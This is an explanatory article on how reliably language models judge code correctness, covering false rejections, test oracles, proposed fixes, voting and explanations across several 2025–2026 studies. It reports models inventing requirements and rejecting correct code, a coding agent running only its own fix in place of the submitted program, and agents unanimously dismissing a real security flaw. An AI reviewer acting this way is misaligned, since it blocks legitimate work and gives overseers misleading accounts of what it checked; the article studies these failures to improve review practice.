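# Checking an LLM's verdict on code by running the code and its proposed fix

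## What a verdict on code claims and what running the code can show

Software teams use large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to review code as well as to write it. In the simplest form of review, the model receives a program and a requirement, which is a plain-language description of what the program should do. Without running the code, it answers YES if the program meets the requirement and NO if it doesn't. Jin and Chen (2026) studied this arrangement in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* and warn that in an automated pipeline the answer may trigger or block later steps. A wrong NO can delay a correct change or prompt a coding agent to try to repair it, while a wrong YES lets a bug through.

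The YES or NO is the *verdict*, and the model that gives it is the *reviewer*. A *false rejection* is a NO on a correct program, and a *false acceptance* is a YES on a buggy one. Researchers count these errors using benchmarks that give every program a *label* recording it as correct or buggy. The label depends on an *oracle*, which decides whether a program's output is right and can be a set of tests with expected values, a reference program, a specification or a person. The false-rejection rate is the share of correct programs that received a NO, and the false-acceptance rate is the share of buggy programs that received a YES. Neither rate means much alone, because a reviewer that answers NO to everything has a false-acceptance rate of zero but a false-rejection rate of 100%.

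Papers also call these errors false positives and false negatives, but which is which varies between papers. Jin and Chen treat correct code as the positive class, so their "false negative" is a false rejection. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), which tests models on hardware designs written in Verilog, treats buggy code as the positive class, so the same error is a false positive. But it reports the two rates as "false acceptance" and "false rejection".

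### Proving a NO and proving a YES

An input is valid if the requirement allows it. A YES means that the program gives a right result on every valid input, and a NO means that it gives a wrong result on at least one. A wrong result on one valid input is therefore enough to prove a NO and refute a YES. Right results prove a YES only if the tests cover every valid input.

The following Python function is adapted from an example in Hillel Wayne's essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*. Given a list `s` and a value `x`, it should return the element just before the first `x`, or `None` if `x` is missing or has nothing before it.

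```python
def before(s, x):
    if x not in s:
        return None
    return s[s.index(x) - 1]
```

A sensible programmer might test that `before([3, 5, 8], 5)` returns 3, that `before([3, 5, 8], 8)` returns 5, and that `before([3, 5, 8], 4)` and `before([], 4)` both return `None`. The function passes all four tests, which together execute every line. But `before([3, 5, 8], 3)` returns 8 when it should return `None`, because `s.index(3)` is 0, subtracting 1 gives −1, and Python treats index −1 as the last element of the list.

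That one call shows that NO is the right verdict on this program. The four passing tests alone were compatible with either verdict, and adding thousands more with `x` somewhere in the middle of the list would not have changed that.

Real code fails in the same way. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) had models review patches that coding agents had written for open-source projects. One patch was meant to make a database lookup in the web framework Django reject any value other than true or false. The agent added a guard that rejected any value `not in (True, False)`, which looks correct. But in Python `1 == True`, so the integer 1 gets past the guard, and one failing test exposes the bug.

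Edsger Dijkstra gave the classic statement of the asymmetry in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), where he wrote that testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". His example was a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 possible pairs, about 18 quadrillion, and trying them all at some tens of microseconds each would have taken more than 10,000 years. A processor core that does a billion multiplications a second would need about seven months. But `before` accepts lists of any length, so no hardware could try every input.

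The saying has exceptions, as Wayne points out. When there are few valid inputs, a tester can try them all. Tests can also complete a proof. If reasoning shows that the program is right on all inputs of a class whenever it is right on one of them, the tester only needs to try one input from each class. For `before`, the classes are `x` missing, `x` in first place and `x` further along, so three tests would have been enough, but the four above skipped a class. The division into classes comes from reading the code, so the guarantee depends on reading it correctly.

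Running the code can confirm a model's NO or refute its YES, but it can't refute a NO, because that would require proving that the code is correct. Overturning a rejection because some tests passed therefore means assuming that the code is also correct on untested inputs, though that may well be a reasonable assumption.

Running the code can refute a specific complaint outright. If the reviewer objects that `before([3, 5, 8], 8)` returns the wrong element, one call shows that it returns 5, as it should. That refutes the complaint, even though the program is still buggy. This is a good reason to ask for complaints in that form. Jin and Chen recommend making the reviewer cite the clause of the requirement that the program violates and give a concrete input and output. A bare NO is closer to a compiler warning that something might be wrong, and Wayne observes that people mostly ignore those.

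A failing run counts as proof that the code is wrong only if the input is valid, the expected result is correct, and the failure comes from the program itself. Mahmud found six "buggy" Verilog modules that did the same job as their correct counterparts and failed only because of simulator quirks. Guo and colleagues discard any generated test whose failure comes from a setup or environment error.

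The expected result can also depend on a single clause of the requirement. Wayne's own repair of the function returns the *last* element of the list when `x` comes first. If the requirement includes this behavior, the Python version above is correct as it stands, and a NO verdict on it is a false rejection.

### What a run can answer

"We ran the code" can mean several things, and they support different conclusions.

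A verdict that code is correct can mean that the program passed a set of tests. Checking this requires inputs with expected outputs, and the result applies only to those inputs.

Running the code can mean running two programs on the same inputs to see whether they behave alike. This takes little work because nobody has to know the right results in advance. But a difference doesn't show which program is wrong, and agreement may only mean that both are wrong in the same way. The comparison also can't cover everything, because no general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs are equivalent.

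Checking a verdict can also mean running the submitted program on the input from the complaint to see whether the claimed failure occurs. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) opens with a case that suits this check. Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, rejected a function for the greatest common divisor. In its explanation, Haiku traced the call `gcd(35, 21)` to `gcd(14, 21)` and showed that the next call repeated the same arguments, so the function would keep calling itself. A reader can test this by running `gcd(35, 21)` and seeing whether it returns an answer.

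An LLM reviewing code can easily run only its own fix, which can show that the fix works but doesn't test whether the original code had the reported fault. Farrag gave OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, 300 short programs to review, with permission to execute Python. The agent issued commands in 171 of the reviews. In 168 of those, it replaced the program under review with its own fix and then ran only the fix. It ran a program as submitted once.

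### The proposed fix as counterfactual evidence

How much code there is to run depends on the prompt. A *verdict-only prompt* asks only for YES or NO. An *explain-and-fix prompt* also asks, after a NO, for a reason and corrected code. Jin and Chen treat the corrected code as "executable counterfactual evidence". A counterfactual is a statement about what would happen if something were different. A complaint about a program implies that changing a certain line would make the program meet the requirement, and the fix is the program with that line changed. One can therefore run the original and the fix side by side to see what acting on the complaint would change, instead of weighing the model's prose.

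In the `gcd` case, Haiku's fix moved the remainder to the second argument. The edited function returned 7 for `gcd(35, 21)` and passed the task's tests. The edit changed the function's behaviour at the point where the explanation had located the fault.

A good fix to `before` returns `None` when `x` is at index 0. The original and fixed versions agree on the four original tests, but on the list `[3, 5, 8]` with `x` equal to 3, the original returns 8 and the fixed version returns `None`. Comparing the two versions therefore finds the decisive input, but someone must still check the requirement to confirm that `None` is right.

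Now suppose the reviewer answers NO for a bad reason. It objects that `s.index(x)` could crash when `x` is missing, and its fix wraps that call in an exception handler. The first two lines of the function body already handle a missing `x`, so the fixed code behaves the same as the original on every input. The comparison correctly shows that the objection is unfounded. But the program still has a different bug, so the NO was right by luck, and reversing it because of the comparison would turn a correct rejection into a false acceptance.

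A fix that makes the program worse is also hard to interpret, because the reviewer may have misread a correct program, or it may have found a real fault and repaired it badly. Running the fix therefore tests the reviewer's complaint, which is only indirect evidence about the original program. Jin and Chen's *fix-guided filter* keeps or reverses a NO verdict by comparing how the original and fixed programs perform on tests and on extra model-generated inputs. This works only if the comparison reflects the original program's correctness often enough.

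### Where the right answer comes from

Most of these checks eventually need an oracle, a way to tell whether a program's behavior is correct. Getting one is a well-known difficulty in software testing, called the *oracle problem*. The standard survey, *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015), compares every real oracle with an imaginary "ground truth" oracle that always gives the right answer. An oracle is *sound* if everything it accepts is right, and *complete* if it accepts everything that is right. In general no oracle can be both. An unsound oracle accepts wrong results and an incomplete one rejects right results, so a test suite used to score a reviewer can make the same two kinds of error as the reviewer.

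The most thorough oracle is a formal specification, but few projects have one. Without one, testers can use the previous version of the program to check behavior that should not have changed, as in regression testing. They can also compare the program with an independently written second version, which Barr and colleagues call a pseudo-oracle. An LLM reviewer's fix resembles a pseudo-oracle, but a weak one, because it is an edit of the program under test and so keeps every fault the LLM failed to notice.

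Sometimes a known relation between results is enough to reveal a bug, even without knowing the right answer. Adding elements to the end of a list shouldn't change what comes before `x`. But `before([3, 5, 8], 3)` gives 8 and `before([3, 5, 8, 9], 3)` gives 9, so at least one of these results is wrong. Recognizing a crash as a fault requires even less knowledge, since a crash is nearly always a fault. The bug in `before` would cause a crash in a language that rejects index −1, but Python accepts that index and raises no error.

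When none of this is available, a person has to judge each output. That is slow and expensive, which explains much of the appeal of a model that reads the requirement and the code and gives an opinion. Building test environments also costs money, and Farrag notes that this cost motivated the use of LLM judges for code. Mahmud writes that review is attractive in hardware design because it is cheap, needs no testbench, and can come before an expensive round of simulation.

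Guo and colleagues could label their patches with each project's official tests, but a developer who has just received a patch from a coding agent often has no tests for the new behaviour. The project's older tests may still run, but, as Farrag says, they may not cover what the change adds.

Sometimes the requirement itself is the problem. Barr and colleagues describe natural-language documentation as often partial and ambiguous, and it can also contradict itself. One exercise in MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python problems, is to find the smallest natural number whose factorial is divisible by the input, and the exercise gives 4 as the answer for an input of 5. But 4! is 24, which is not divisible by 5. Anyone writing a test or reviewing code for this exercise has to choose between the description and the example. Guo and colleagues let their reviewer answer "uncertain", and Mahmud's could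 abstain, but Jin and Chen's prompts allow only YES or NO.

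## How often unchecked verdicts are wrong

Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, gave three models more than 700 correct Python programs, each with its requirement, and counted how often the models answered YES. The programs came from three public benchmarks, MBPP, HumanEval (164 short functions with written descriptions) and QuixBugs (40 classic algorithms, each in a correct and a defective version). OpenAI's GPT-4o accepted 52.4% of the correct HumanEval programs when the prompt asked only for a verdict, 22.0% when it also asked for an explanation, and 11.0% when it asked for a fix as well. The acceptance rate fell much less for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash (from 59.1% to 53.0%) and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (from 78.0% to 67.0%).

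This was a surprise, because asking a model to work through its reasons often makes it more accurate. Jin and Chen blamed "over-correction", a tendency to assume that the code must have a flaw, and tried two prompts that didn't ask for a fix. One asked the model to describe what the program should do and what it does, then compare the two. With that prompt, GPT-4o accepted 85.4% of the correct HumanEval programs. But the study contained no buggy programs, so a model that answered YES to everything would have scored 100%. We therefore can't tell from this result whether the prompt made GPT-4o more accurate or just more lenient.

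In 2026, Jin and Chen paired every correct program with a buggy one that had the same requirement, which gave 164 pairs from HumanEval, 533 from MBPP and 40 from QuixBugs. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two small models with downloadable weights, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 3.1 24B. Farrag later averaged the results over models and benchmarks. The false-rejection rate, the share of correct programs judged wrong, was 41.9% with the verdict-only prompt and 60.7% with the explain-and-fix prompt. The false-acceptance rate, the share of buggy programs judged correct, was 11.5% with the verdict-only prompt and 7.9% with the explain-and-fix prompt.

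The false rejection rate rose for every model on every benchmark, by between 3.8 and 52.0 percentage points. The largest rise was for GPT-4o on MBPP, from 35.9% to 87.9%. It wrongly rejected 451 correct programs, up from 184, and accepted almost no buggy ones, down from 19. A team that cares most about avoiding missed bugs might accept this, but most teams would stop reading the reviews.

Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code into twelve categories. In 48.2% of them, the model claimed an error in the program's logic, often without giving a testable example. The model invented a requirement in another 14.1%, claimed a boundary error such as `<` in place of `<=` in 13.2%, and misread the requirement in 11.7%. Complaints about style, speed or rounding were rare. Running the code can't refute an invented requirement, so someone has to check the text to see that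 it isn't there.

The categories are based on the assumption that the rejected programs were correct. Some of these programs were faulty, so some of the "logic errors" may well have been real.

### The same programs with models of late 2026

The five models date from 2024 and 2025, so their error rates are now mainly of historical interest. Farrag repeated the experiment in November 2026 with six models from six vendors: Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, GLM 5.3 Flash, Qwen 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo V2.6 Flash. Most are their vendors' lighter models. Farrag used Jin and Chen's programs and prompts, and added Java translations of the HumanEval programs. Each model reviewed each program once with each prompt.

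Farrag first ran every program against the strongest public tests for its task, dropped those whose labels the tests did not confirm, and removed duplicates. This left 1,036 programs with what Farrag calls *audited* labels, 424 correct and 612 buggy. Before the main run, Farrag also set five percentage points as the smallest rise in false rejection that should make a team change its prompt.

On audited labels, the false-rejection rate was 10.6% with the verdict-only prompt, 14.0% when the prompt also asked for an explanation, and 16.0% with the explain-and-fix prompt. Farrag compared each model's two verdicts on the same program and estimated the rise from verdict-only to explain-and-fix at 5.4 points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 6.7). The interval excludes zero, so the prompt effect is real, but it could be above or below the five-point threshold. The false-acceptance rate barely changed,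 from 1.0% to 0.8%.

When the richer prompt changed the verdict on a correct program, it usually changed it from YES to NO. Of 2,537 pairs of verdicts on correct programs, 158 changed in that direction and 22 changed from NO to YES, so the prompt did more than make the verdicts noisier.

Even so, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of prompt. With the verdict-only prompt, GLM 5.3 Flash wrongly rejected 1.9% of correct programs and GPT-6 Luna rejected 24.8%, a difference several times larger than the prompt made for any model. Farrag also tested stronger models from two of the same families. With the explain-and-fix prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly rejected 3.8% where Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6%, and Qwen 3.7 Plus rejected 9.4% where Qwen 3.8 Flash rejected 18.4%. Compared with the verdict-only prompt, the explain-and-fix prompt added about two percentage points for each stronger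 model and roughly eight for each lighter one. These results suggest that over-correction shrinks as models improve, though they cover only two pairs of models.

Farrag then checked disputed programs against their written requirements and found that 79 of the programs labeled correct failed on valid inputs. Under the corrected, or *adjudicated*, labels, the false rejection rate was 3.7% with the verdict-only prompt and 5.9% with explain-and-fix. This 2.2-point rise was clearly below the five-point threshold.

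### Why the rates differ so much

The 60.7% and 5.9% figures differ by a factor of about ten, though they come from the same prompt and largely the same programs. Farrag also scored the new models on the benchmark's original labels, which helps separate the causes of the difference.

| Models and labels | False rejection, verdict-only | False rejection, explain-and-fix | False acceptance, verdict-only | False acceptance, explain-and-fix |
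|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five models of 2024–25, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% | 11.5% | 7.9% |
| Six models of late 2026, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% | 6.8% | 5.6% |
| Six models of late 2026, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Six models of late 2026, adjudicated labels | 3.7% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

The largest drop, from 60.7% to 20.3%, came when the models changed and the labels stayed the same. Better models are the obvious explanation, but Farrag also used different sampling settings (which control how random each answer is), a different system prompt and different ways of accessing the models, and the data don't show how much each of these contributed.

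The audit explains much of the next step. In the original files, the 533 MBPP pairs cover only 91 requirements, so one bad label can count against a model several times. Eight faulty MBPP programs labeled "correct" appeared 46 times in total. Some "buggy" labels were also wrong. In 28 cases, the "buggy" program differed from an apparently correct one only in indentation, which the prompt told the models to ignore. A model that followed this instruction and answered YES was marked as making a false acceptance. Label errors don't explain the whole step, because the audited figures also include Java programs and average the results differently.

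The last drop, from 16.0% to 5.9%, is due to the 79 faulty programs. Under the explain-and-fix prompt, the six models rejected audited "correct" programs and proposed a usable fix 406 times, but only 121 of those rejections concerned programs that still counted as correct after adjudication. In the other 70% or so, the code really was wrong. Java programs had the highest false-rejection rate on audited labels, 21.5%, and many of the Java translations had faults that their Python originals lacked, such as integer overflow.

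Twenty-nine of the faulty programs fail only at a numeric limit, for instance when an integer grows too large for its type. Whether to count such programs as faulty is partly a matter of taste. If they count as correct, the false rejection rate on adjudicated labels rises to 5.0% for verdict-only and 8.7% for explain-and-fix.

The prompt's relative effect varied much less than the false-rejection rates did. The explain-and-fix prompt produced 1.45 times as many false rejections as the verdict-only prompt in the original study, and between 1.37 and 1.51 times as many across the scorings that Farrag compared. A similar proportional increase adds far fewer false rejections when the starting rate is 4% than when it is 42%.

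The adjudicated rate is probably a little too low. Farrag looked for defects mostly in programs that some model had rejected, so a faulty program that every model accepted could easily have kept its "correct" label.

The false-acceptance rate of about 1% deserves more suspicion, because it covers only the benchmark's own buggy programs, most of which have a deliberately planted fault. Farrag removed the 79 faulty "correct" programs from the count and did not add them to the buggy side. Subtraction gives a rough estimate of how the models did on them. The six models gave 474 verdicts on these programs, which account for 285 of the 406 rejections, so the models rejected them about 60% of the time and accepted them about 40% of the time. Since Farrag mostly found these faults by following up rejections, the models' true record on such faults is probably worse. It would be unfair to expect a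 1% miss rate on subtle faults that also got past the benchmark's creators, but a reviewer is most useful for catching faults like these.

### Real bugs and planted bugs in hardware code

Mahmud compared the two kinds of bug using RTLReviewBench, a benchmark of 114 pairs of Verilog modules. In each pair, one module passes its simulation tests and the other fails them. The failing module has a real mistake by a code-generating model in 97 pairs and a fault that an engineer inserted by hand in the other 17. Twelve models reviewed each module separately, without a simulator.

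Mahmud also tested 42 of the designs with a synthetic bug, made by changing a single operator or value in the correct module. The twelve models together missed the real bug in 28 of 504 checks (5.6%) and the synthetic bug in 9 of 504 (1.8%). The false rejection rate was nearly the same in both runs, as expected, because the correct modules were the same. Mahmud's explanation is that a synthetic change leaves one visibly odd token, while a bug from a code-generating model sits inside code generated to look right. If that also holds for Python, miss rates on synthetic bugs understate how often LLMs miss bugs in code from coding agents.

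Most of the errors were still false rejections. Across all twelve models, Mahmud counted 325 rejections of correct modules and 59 missed bugs. Eleven models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but their false-rejection rates ranged from 1.8% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 58.8% for the much older GPT-4.1. Gemini 3.8 Flash caught every bug but rejected 13.2% of the correct modules. The twelfth model, Llama 3.3 70B, missed 26.3% of the bugs and rejected 41.2% of the correct modules.

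The reasons for rejection resemble the ones from Python. Models misapplied the language's rules, for example on how many bits an intermediate result keeps. They also invented requirements about timing or reset behavior and objected to legal constructs from SystemVerilog, a newer version of the language. Only one module was rejected by all twelve models. They had read its specification correctly, and the supposedly correct design did not match it.

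These rates carry over poorly from one task to another. Claude Haiku 5.5 was among the best hardware reviewers, with a false-rejection rate of 1.8%, but with Farrag's verdict-only prompt it wrongly rejected 10.8% of the audited programs. Some of that gap must come from faulty labels, but a team still can't expect a model's published false-rejection rate to hold on its own code.

### Models that accept too much

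Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, found the opposite pattern. They used 500 tasks from SV-COMP, an annual competition for software-verification tools. Each task pairs a C program with a property that should hold on every execution, for instance that the program always terminates or never writes outside its allotted memory. The property holds in half of the tasks. Fourteen models reasoned through the code and then answered OKAY or ERROR.

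In one complete run, the fourteen models gave 1,069 wrong OKAY answers and 148 wrong ERROR answers. They accepted roughly 31% of the programs that violated the property and rejected roughly 4% of those that satisfied it. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, was right on 98.3% of the programs where the property held and 92.0% of those where it failed. Four models caught fewer than half of the violations. The models missed more violations in longer programs, and even Claude Opus 4.7 caught only 77.7% in programs of 101 to 200 lines. Most models' accuracy on safe programs stayed about the same as length increased.

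Bayer and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 classify the wrong OKAY answers. In 44% of them, the model that gave the answer had overlooked the input or path that triggers the failure. In another 27%, it had found the problem but then dismissed it. For example, one program writes 41 bytes into a 40-byte structure. The coding model Devstral 2 worked out both numbers correctly, but answered OKAY because it reasoned that the extra byte would land in memory the program could access anyway. It was probably right that the program wouldn't crash, but the question was whether the write stayed inside the structure.

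In an older study, *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) had eight models judge Java and Python functions, some written by people and the rest by the models themselves. The best judge, GPT-4-turbo, accepted 50% of the wrong Java methods and rejected 28% of the correct ones. On Python, it accepted 35% of the wrong functions and rejected 54% of the correct ones.

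Crupi and colleagues also report that the judges overrated code written by models and underrated code written by people. They measured this by subtracting the average test result from the average verdict, with 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. But they had already discarded every problem whose human solution failed its tests, so all the human code scored 1 on the tests and no judge could overrate it. GPT-4-turbo's score of −0.47 on human-written Java means only that it rejected 47% of those methods.

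The finding still has some merit. GPT-4-turbo rejected 28% of all the correct Java methods, including those written by humans, so it must have rejected the correct model-written ones less often than that. It may have rejected human-written methods more often because their style was unfamiliar, as Crupi and colleagues suggest. But models tend to succeed on easier problems, so their correct solutions may have been easier to judge.

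### What seems to set the direction of error

The difficulty of finding the fault is probably the biggest factor. A short function with one planted bug has little code to check, so a reviewer's mistakes there will mostly be reports of faults that don't exist. A 200-line C program that must be safe on every execution has many paths, and a reviewer that overlooks one can wrongly answer OKAY. The higher miss rate on Mahmud's real bugs and the models' record on the 79 faulty "correct" programs in Farrag's replication both fit this explanation.

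The wording of the question also matters. Bayer and colleagues told the models to answer OKAY if the property in question held, even if the code had other problems, which left little room for invented requirements. Jin and Chen told the model to act as a senior engineer who specializes in code review, and asked for an explanation and a fix only if it answered NO.

In that prompt, GPT-4o gives its verdict before its explanation, and it doesn't reason privately before it answers, so writing the explanation can't have led it to answer NO. The request for a justification and a fix must have been enough to shift the answer.

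The standard format asked for the verdict and then a reason, but Mahmud also tried telling the models to trace the design step by step before deciding. GPT-4.1's false-rejection rate fell from 58.8% to 19.3%, but its false-acceptance rate rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. For GPT-4.1 mini, false rejection fell from 53.5% to 18.4% and false acceptance rose from 2.6% to 14.0%. So part of the improvement came from these two models answering YES more often. For Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with downloadable weights, false rejection fell from 38.6% to 15.8% while false acceptance stayed at 3.5%. Models that already reasoned at length changed little.

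Bayer and colleagues' prompt also puts the reasoning first, which may have added to the wrong OKAY answers. Nobody seems to have varied difficulty, wording and order in one experiment, so how much each contributes is unclear. But it isn't safe to assume that LLM reviewers are generally too strict.

### How many rejections concern correct code

Someone who receives a NO wants to know how likely it is that the code is fine. The false-rejection rate alone doesn't answer this, because it is the share of correct programs that get a NO, not the share of NOs that go to correct programs. That also depends on the *base rate*, which here means the share of submitted programs that are buggy.

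Suppose that 10 of 100 submitted programs are buggy and that the reviewer has the explain-and-fix error rates on adjudicated labels. It wrongly rejects 5.9% of the 90 correct programs, or about 5.3, and rightly rejects 99.2% of the 10 buggy ones, or about 9.9. Of these roughly 15 rejections, 34.7% are of correct code, by Farrag's calculation from unrounded rates. At the audited false-rejection rate of 16.0%, the reviewer rejects 14.4 correct programs and the same 9.9 buggy ones, so the share rises to 59.2%.

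In general, with *b* buggy programs in 100, a false-rejection rate *r* and a false-acceptance rate *a*, the share of rejections that concern correct code is

(100 − *b*) × *r* / [(100 − *b*) × *r* + *b* × (1 − *a*)].

If 30 programs in 100 are buggy, the share of rejections that concern correct code falls to 12.1% on adjudicated labels and 27.3% on audited labels. It falls because the reviewer has fewer correct programs to reject and more buggy ones to catch, not because the reviewer has improved. If only 2 programs in 100 are buggy, about three quarters of the rejections concern correct code, even with the adjudicated rates. A reviewer that seems useful on an agent's rough first drafts can therefore be a nuisance on code that has already been tested.

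If 10 in every 100 programs were buggy, the average rates from Jin and Chen's 2026 study imply that about 86% of rejections would be of correct code. A tendency to accept code doesn't remove the problem. The fourteen models that Bayer and colleagues tested rarely raised a false alarm, but they missed so many real faults that, with their pooled error rates and the same share of buggy programs, about 35% of ERROR answers would still be wrong.

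A YES is more likely to be right. If 10 of 100 programs are buggy and the reviewer accepts 0.8% of buggy programs, fewer than one accepted program in 1,000 is buggy. But if the 10 bugs were as subtle as those in the 79 faulty "correct" programs, and the reviewer missed 40% of them, about one accepted program in 22 would be buggy.

The share of warnings that are false can vary widely between tools, even on the same code. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, had coding agents search nine C and C++ projects, including parts of the Linux kernel, for security flaws. The base rate of flaws in such projects is very low. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, raised 22 warnings, of which 9% were false. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, raised 54, of which 74% were false. On a separate set of 110 known C and C++ flaws, Codex found 66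 and Claude Code 65, so Claude Code's higher share of false warnings did not come with better detection.

The small number of warnings is one reason to treat the 9% figure with caution. Another is that Li and colleagues used Codex to decide which warnings were false, so Codex was in effect checking its own work, although people reviewed a sample.

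## Why agreement, explanation and stated confidence do not replace a check

A team that can't run the code can still look for signs that a verdict is sound by asking more reviewers, reading the reviewer's explanation, or asking the reviewer how sure it is. These signs are somewhat informative, but least so for the reviewers that most need checking.

### Ten reviewers and one test

*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) reports a striking failure of agreement. Teams of LLM agents spent 31 days looking for security flaws in seven targets, including the encryption library OpenSSL. The first OpenSSL campaign used more than 80 agents. Ten of them, including a stronger model that acted as arbiter, reviewed a suspected flaw in how OpenSSL decrypts messages, and all ten confirmed it, with a severity score of 5.9 out of 10.

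The suspected flaw was a *padding oracle*. "Oracle" here means something whose responses give an attacker information, not a way to judge test results. In the message format involved, the sender encrypts the message with a new key, pads that key in a fixed pattern, and encrypts the padded key for the recipient. In an attack that Daniel Bleichenbacher published in 1998, the attacker sends the recipient many altered versions of the encrypted key. If the recipient's software responds differently when the decrypted padding is valid, each response narrows down what the key can be.

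The agents wrongly assumed that valid padding meant OpenSSL had recovered the real key, so decryption would succeed and an attacker could tell valid padding from invalid. The assumption holds only for the original ciphertext. When an altered version happens to produce valid padding, the key inside it is wrong and the message fails its integrity check. The attacker then sees the same failure as with invalid padding.

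Another agent, which started without the others' conclusions, compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. Three were enough because the claim was specific. If it were true, the two cases with a wrong key would have returned different values, but they returned identical ones.

Agarwal sometimes writes that all 80-odd agents endorsed the flaw, but mentions only the ten reviewers in the detailed account. Ten reviews that rest on the same wrong premise are little better evidence than one. Agarwal later required a reproduction step.

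Agents can also agree to dismiss a real flaw. In the color-management library Little CMS, agents found an integer overflow, and the reviewing agents unanimously told Agarwal not to report it. They argued that an attacker would need an input of at least 174 MB and had no plausible way to deliver one. Agarwal overrode them and had another agent search the range of possible dimensions for a smaller input that would trigger the overflow. It found one of 4.8 KB, and the flaw now has a public identifier, CVE-2026-41254.

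In a third case, three agents read the same specification for the wolfSSL library and all got the byte order wrong. A stronger agent that had not seen their reasoning caught the mistake.

These are memorable cases from one person's project, and Agarwal does not report how often unanimous agents were right. To know how reliable agreement usually is, we need a study that counted votes.

### Why more votes add little

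Voting removes errors when the voters make different ones. Suppose a reviewer is wrong 16% of the time, and we ask it five times and take the majority answer. If each answer were wrong independently of the others, the majority would be wrong only about 3% of the time. If the reviewer misreads the same programs every time, the majority is still wrong 16% of the time. Errors that tend to occur on the same programs are called *correlated*.

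Mahmud tested majority voting on hardware designs. Three models each reviewed 228 Verilog modules five times, with a sampling setting that lets answers vary. Between 93% and 94% of the modules got five identical votes. Taking the majority lowered accuracy by 0 to 1.3 percentage points compared with a single answer. GPT-5.4 was wrong on about 16% of modules in an average single run and on 16.7% by majority vote, so its errors were almost entirely correlated across runs.

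| Model | Unanimous and right | Unanimous and wrong | Split vote | Split vote with a wrong majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 213 | 2 | 13 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 205 | 9 | 14 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 184 | 28 | 16 | 10 |

When Claude Haiku 5.5 gave the same verdict five times, it was wrong less than 1% of the time, but such verdicts from GPT-5.4 were wrong 13% of the time, which is little better than its average. So unanimity is reassuring mainly when the reviewer is already good. A split vote is more useful because it is a good reason to run a simulation. The majority was wrong in 23 of the 43 split votes.

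Farrag provides a smaller piece of evidence from Python and Java. Among rejections of audited "correct" programs, 167 happened to get a second answer to the same request, and 28 of those second answers were YES. Asking again would therefore have removed about one in six of these rejections. Some of the other 139 rejections were probably right, since many of the audited programs later turned out to be faulty.

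Asking a different model ought to work better than asking the same one again, but models from different companies learn from much of the same text. Agarwal cites Kim and colleagues (2025), who found that when two LLMs are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and that errors are more correlated among more capable models. The 60% figure doesn't apply directly to YES-or-NO verdicts, because two reviewers that are both wrong about a program always give the same answer. For those verdicts, the relevant measure is how often both reviewers are wrong about the same program.

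Mahmud's results on agreement between models are fairly encouraging. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which represented the two most accurate model families in the study, agreed on 219 of the 228 modules and were right on 217 of those. Their shared verdicts were wrong 0.9% of the time, compared with 2.6% and 3.1% for the individual models. The other nine modules could go to a simulator. But this is a favorable case, because both models were already very accurate. A majority vote of three models did no better than the best single model when Mahmud chose the three without looking at the modules used for scoring.

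Using a second model family also helped in one of Agarwal's campaigns, where OpenAI's Codex found mistakes in 3 of 19 proposed fixes that Claude agents had approved.

Agreement between models can expose a bad label, as it did for the one hardware module that all twelve of Mahmud's models rejected. But a person had to read the specification to confirm that the label was wrong, because the models could all have made the same mistake.

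### What the explanations get right

An explanation seems to offer more than a vote because a reader can follow it. Three studies measured how often an LLM's explanation was correct when it had correctly rejected code, and their results differed widely.

Jin and Chen used GPT-4o to compare each explanation with the benchmark's record of the bug. The explanations matched the recorded symptom, such as wrong output or a crash, in 91% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, but matched the recorded type of bug in only 38% to 75%. Jin and Chen conclude that models can identify what goes wrong much more reliably than why.

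The symptom score is less impressive than it looks, because there are only a few symptoms to choose from and the one given for a rejected program is nearly always wrong results. The type score is probably too strict. One of Jin and Chen's examples is a function that should count the digits of a number by looping until the number reaches 0, but whose loop stops at 12. The model's explanation was that this condition, which it quoted, would stop the loop too early. This would have led a programmer to the right line, but it counted as a mismatch because it described the bug as missing logic and the benchmark's label is "value misuse".

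Farrag used judge models to assess whether the explanations pointed to the right place. For each correct rejection, a judge model received the requirement, the buggy and correct programs, the lines that differed between them, and the explanation without its corrected code. The judges found that the explanation identified the planted change in 99.5% of 3,643 reviews and correctly described a consequence in 99.1%. No person checked these judgments, but in a control test the judges caught all 30 explanations that Farrag had altered to attribute the bug to a correct line in the same program.

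Mahmud's audit of 1,309 correct rejections falls in between, with 94% of explanations citing the real defect. Two models judged each explanation, a third settled disagreements, and a person checked every explanation the models marked as a false claim. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cited the real defect every time, while Llama 3.3 70B did so in 56% of its correct rejections. Without Llama, the average is about 97%. In one case, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected a module that reset at the wrong time, but they objected to legal syntax and never mentioned the reset.

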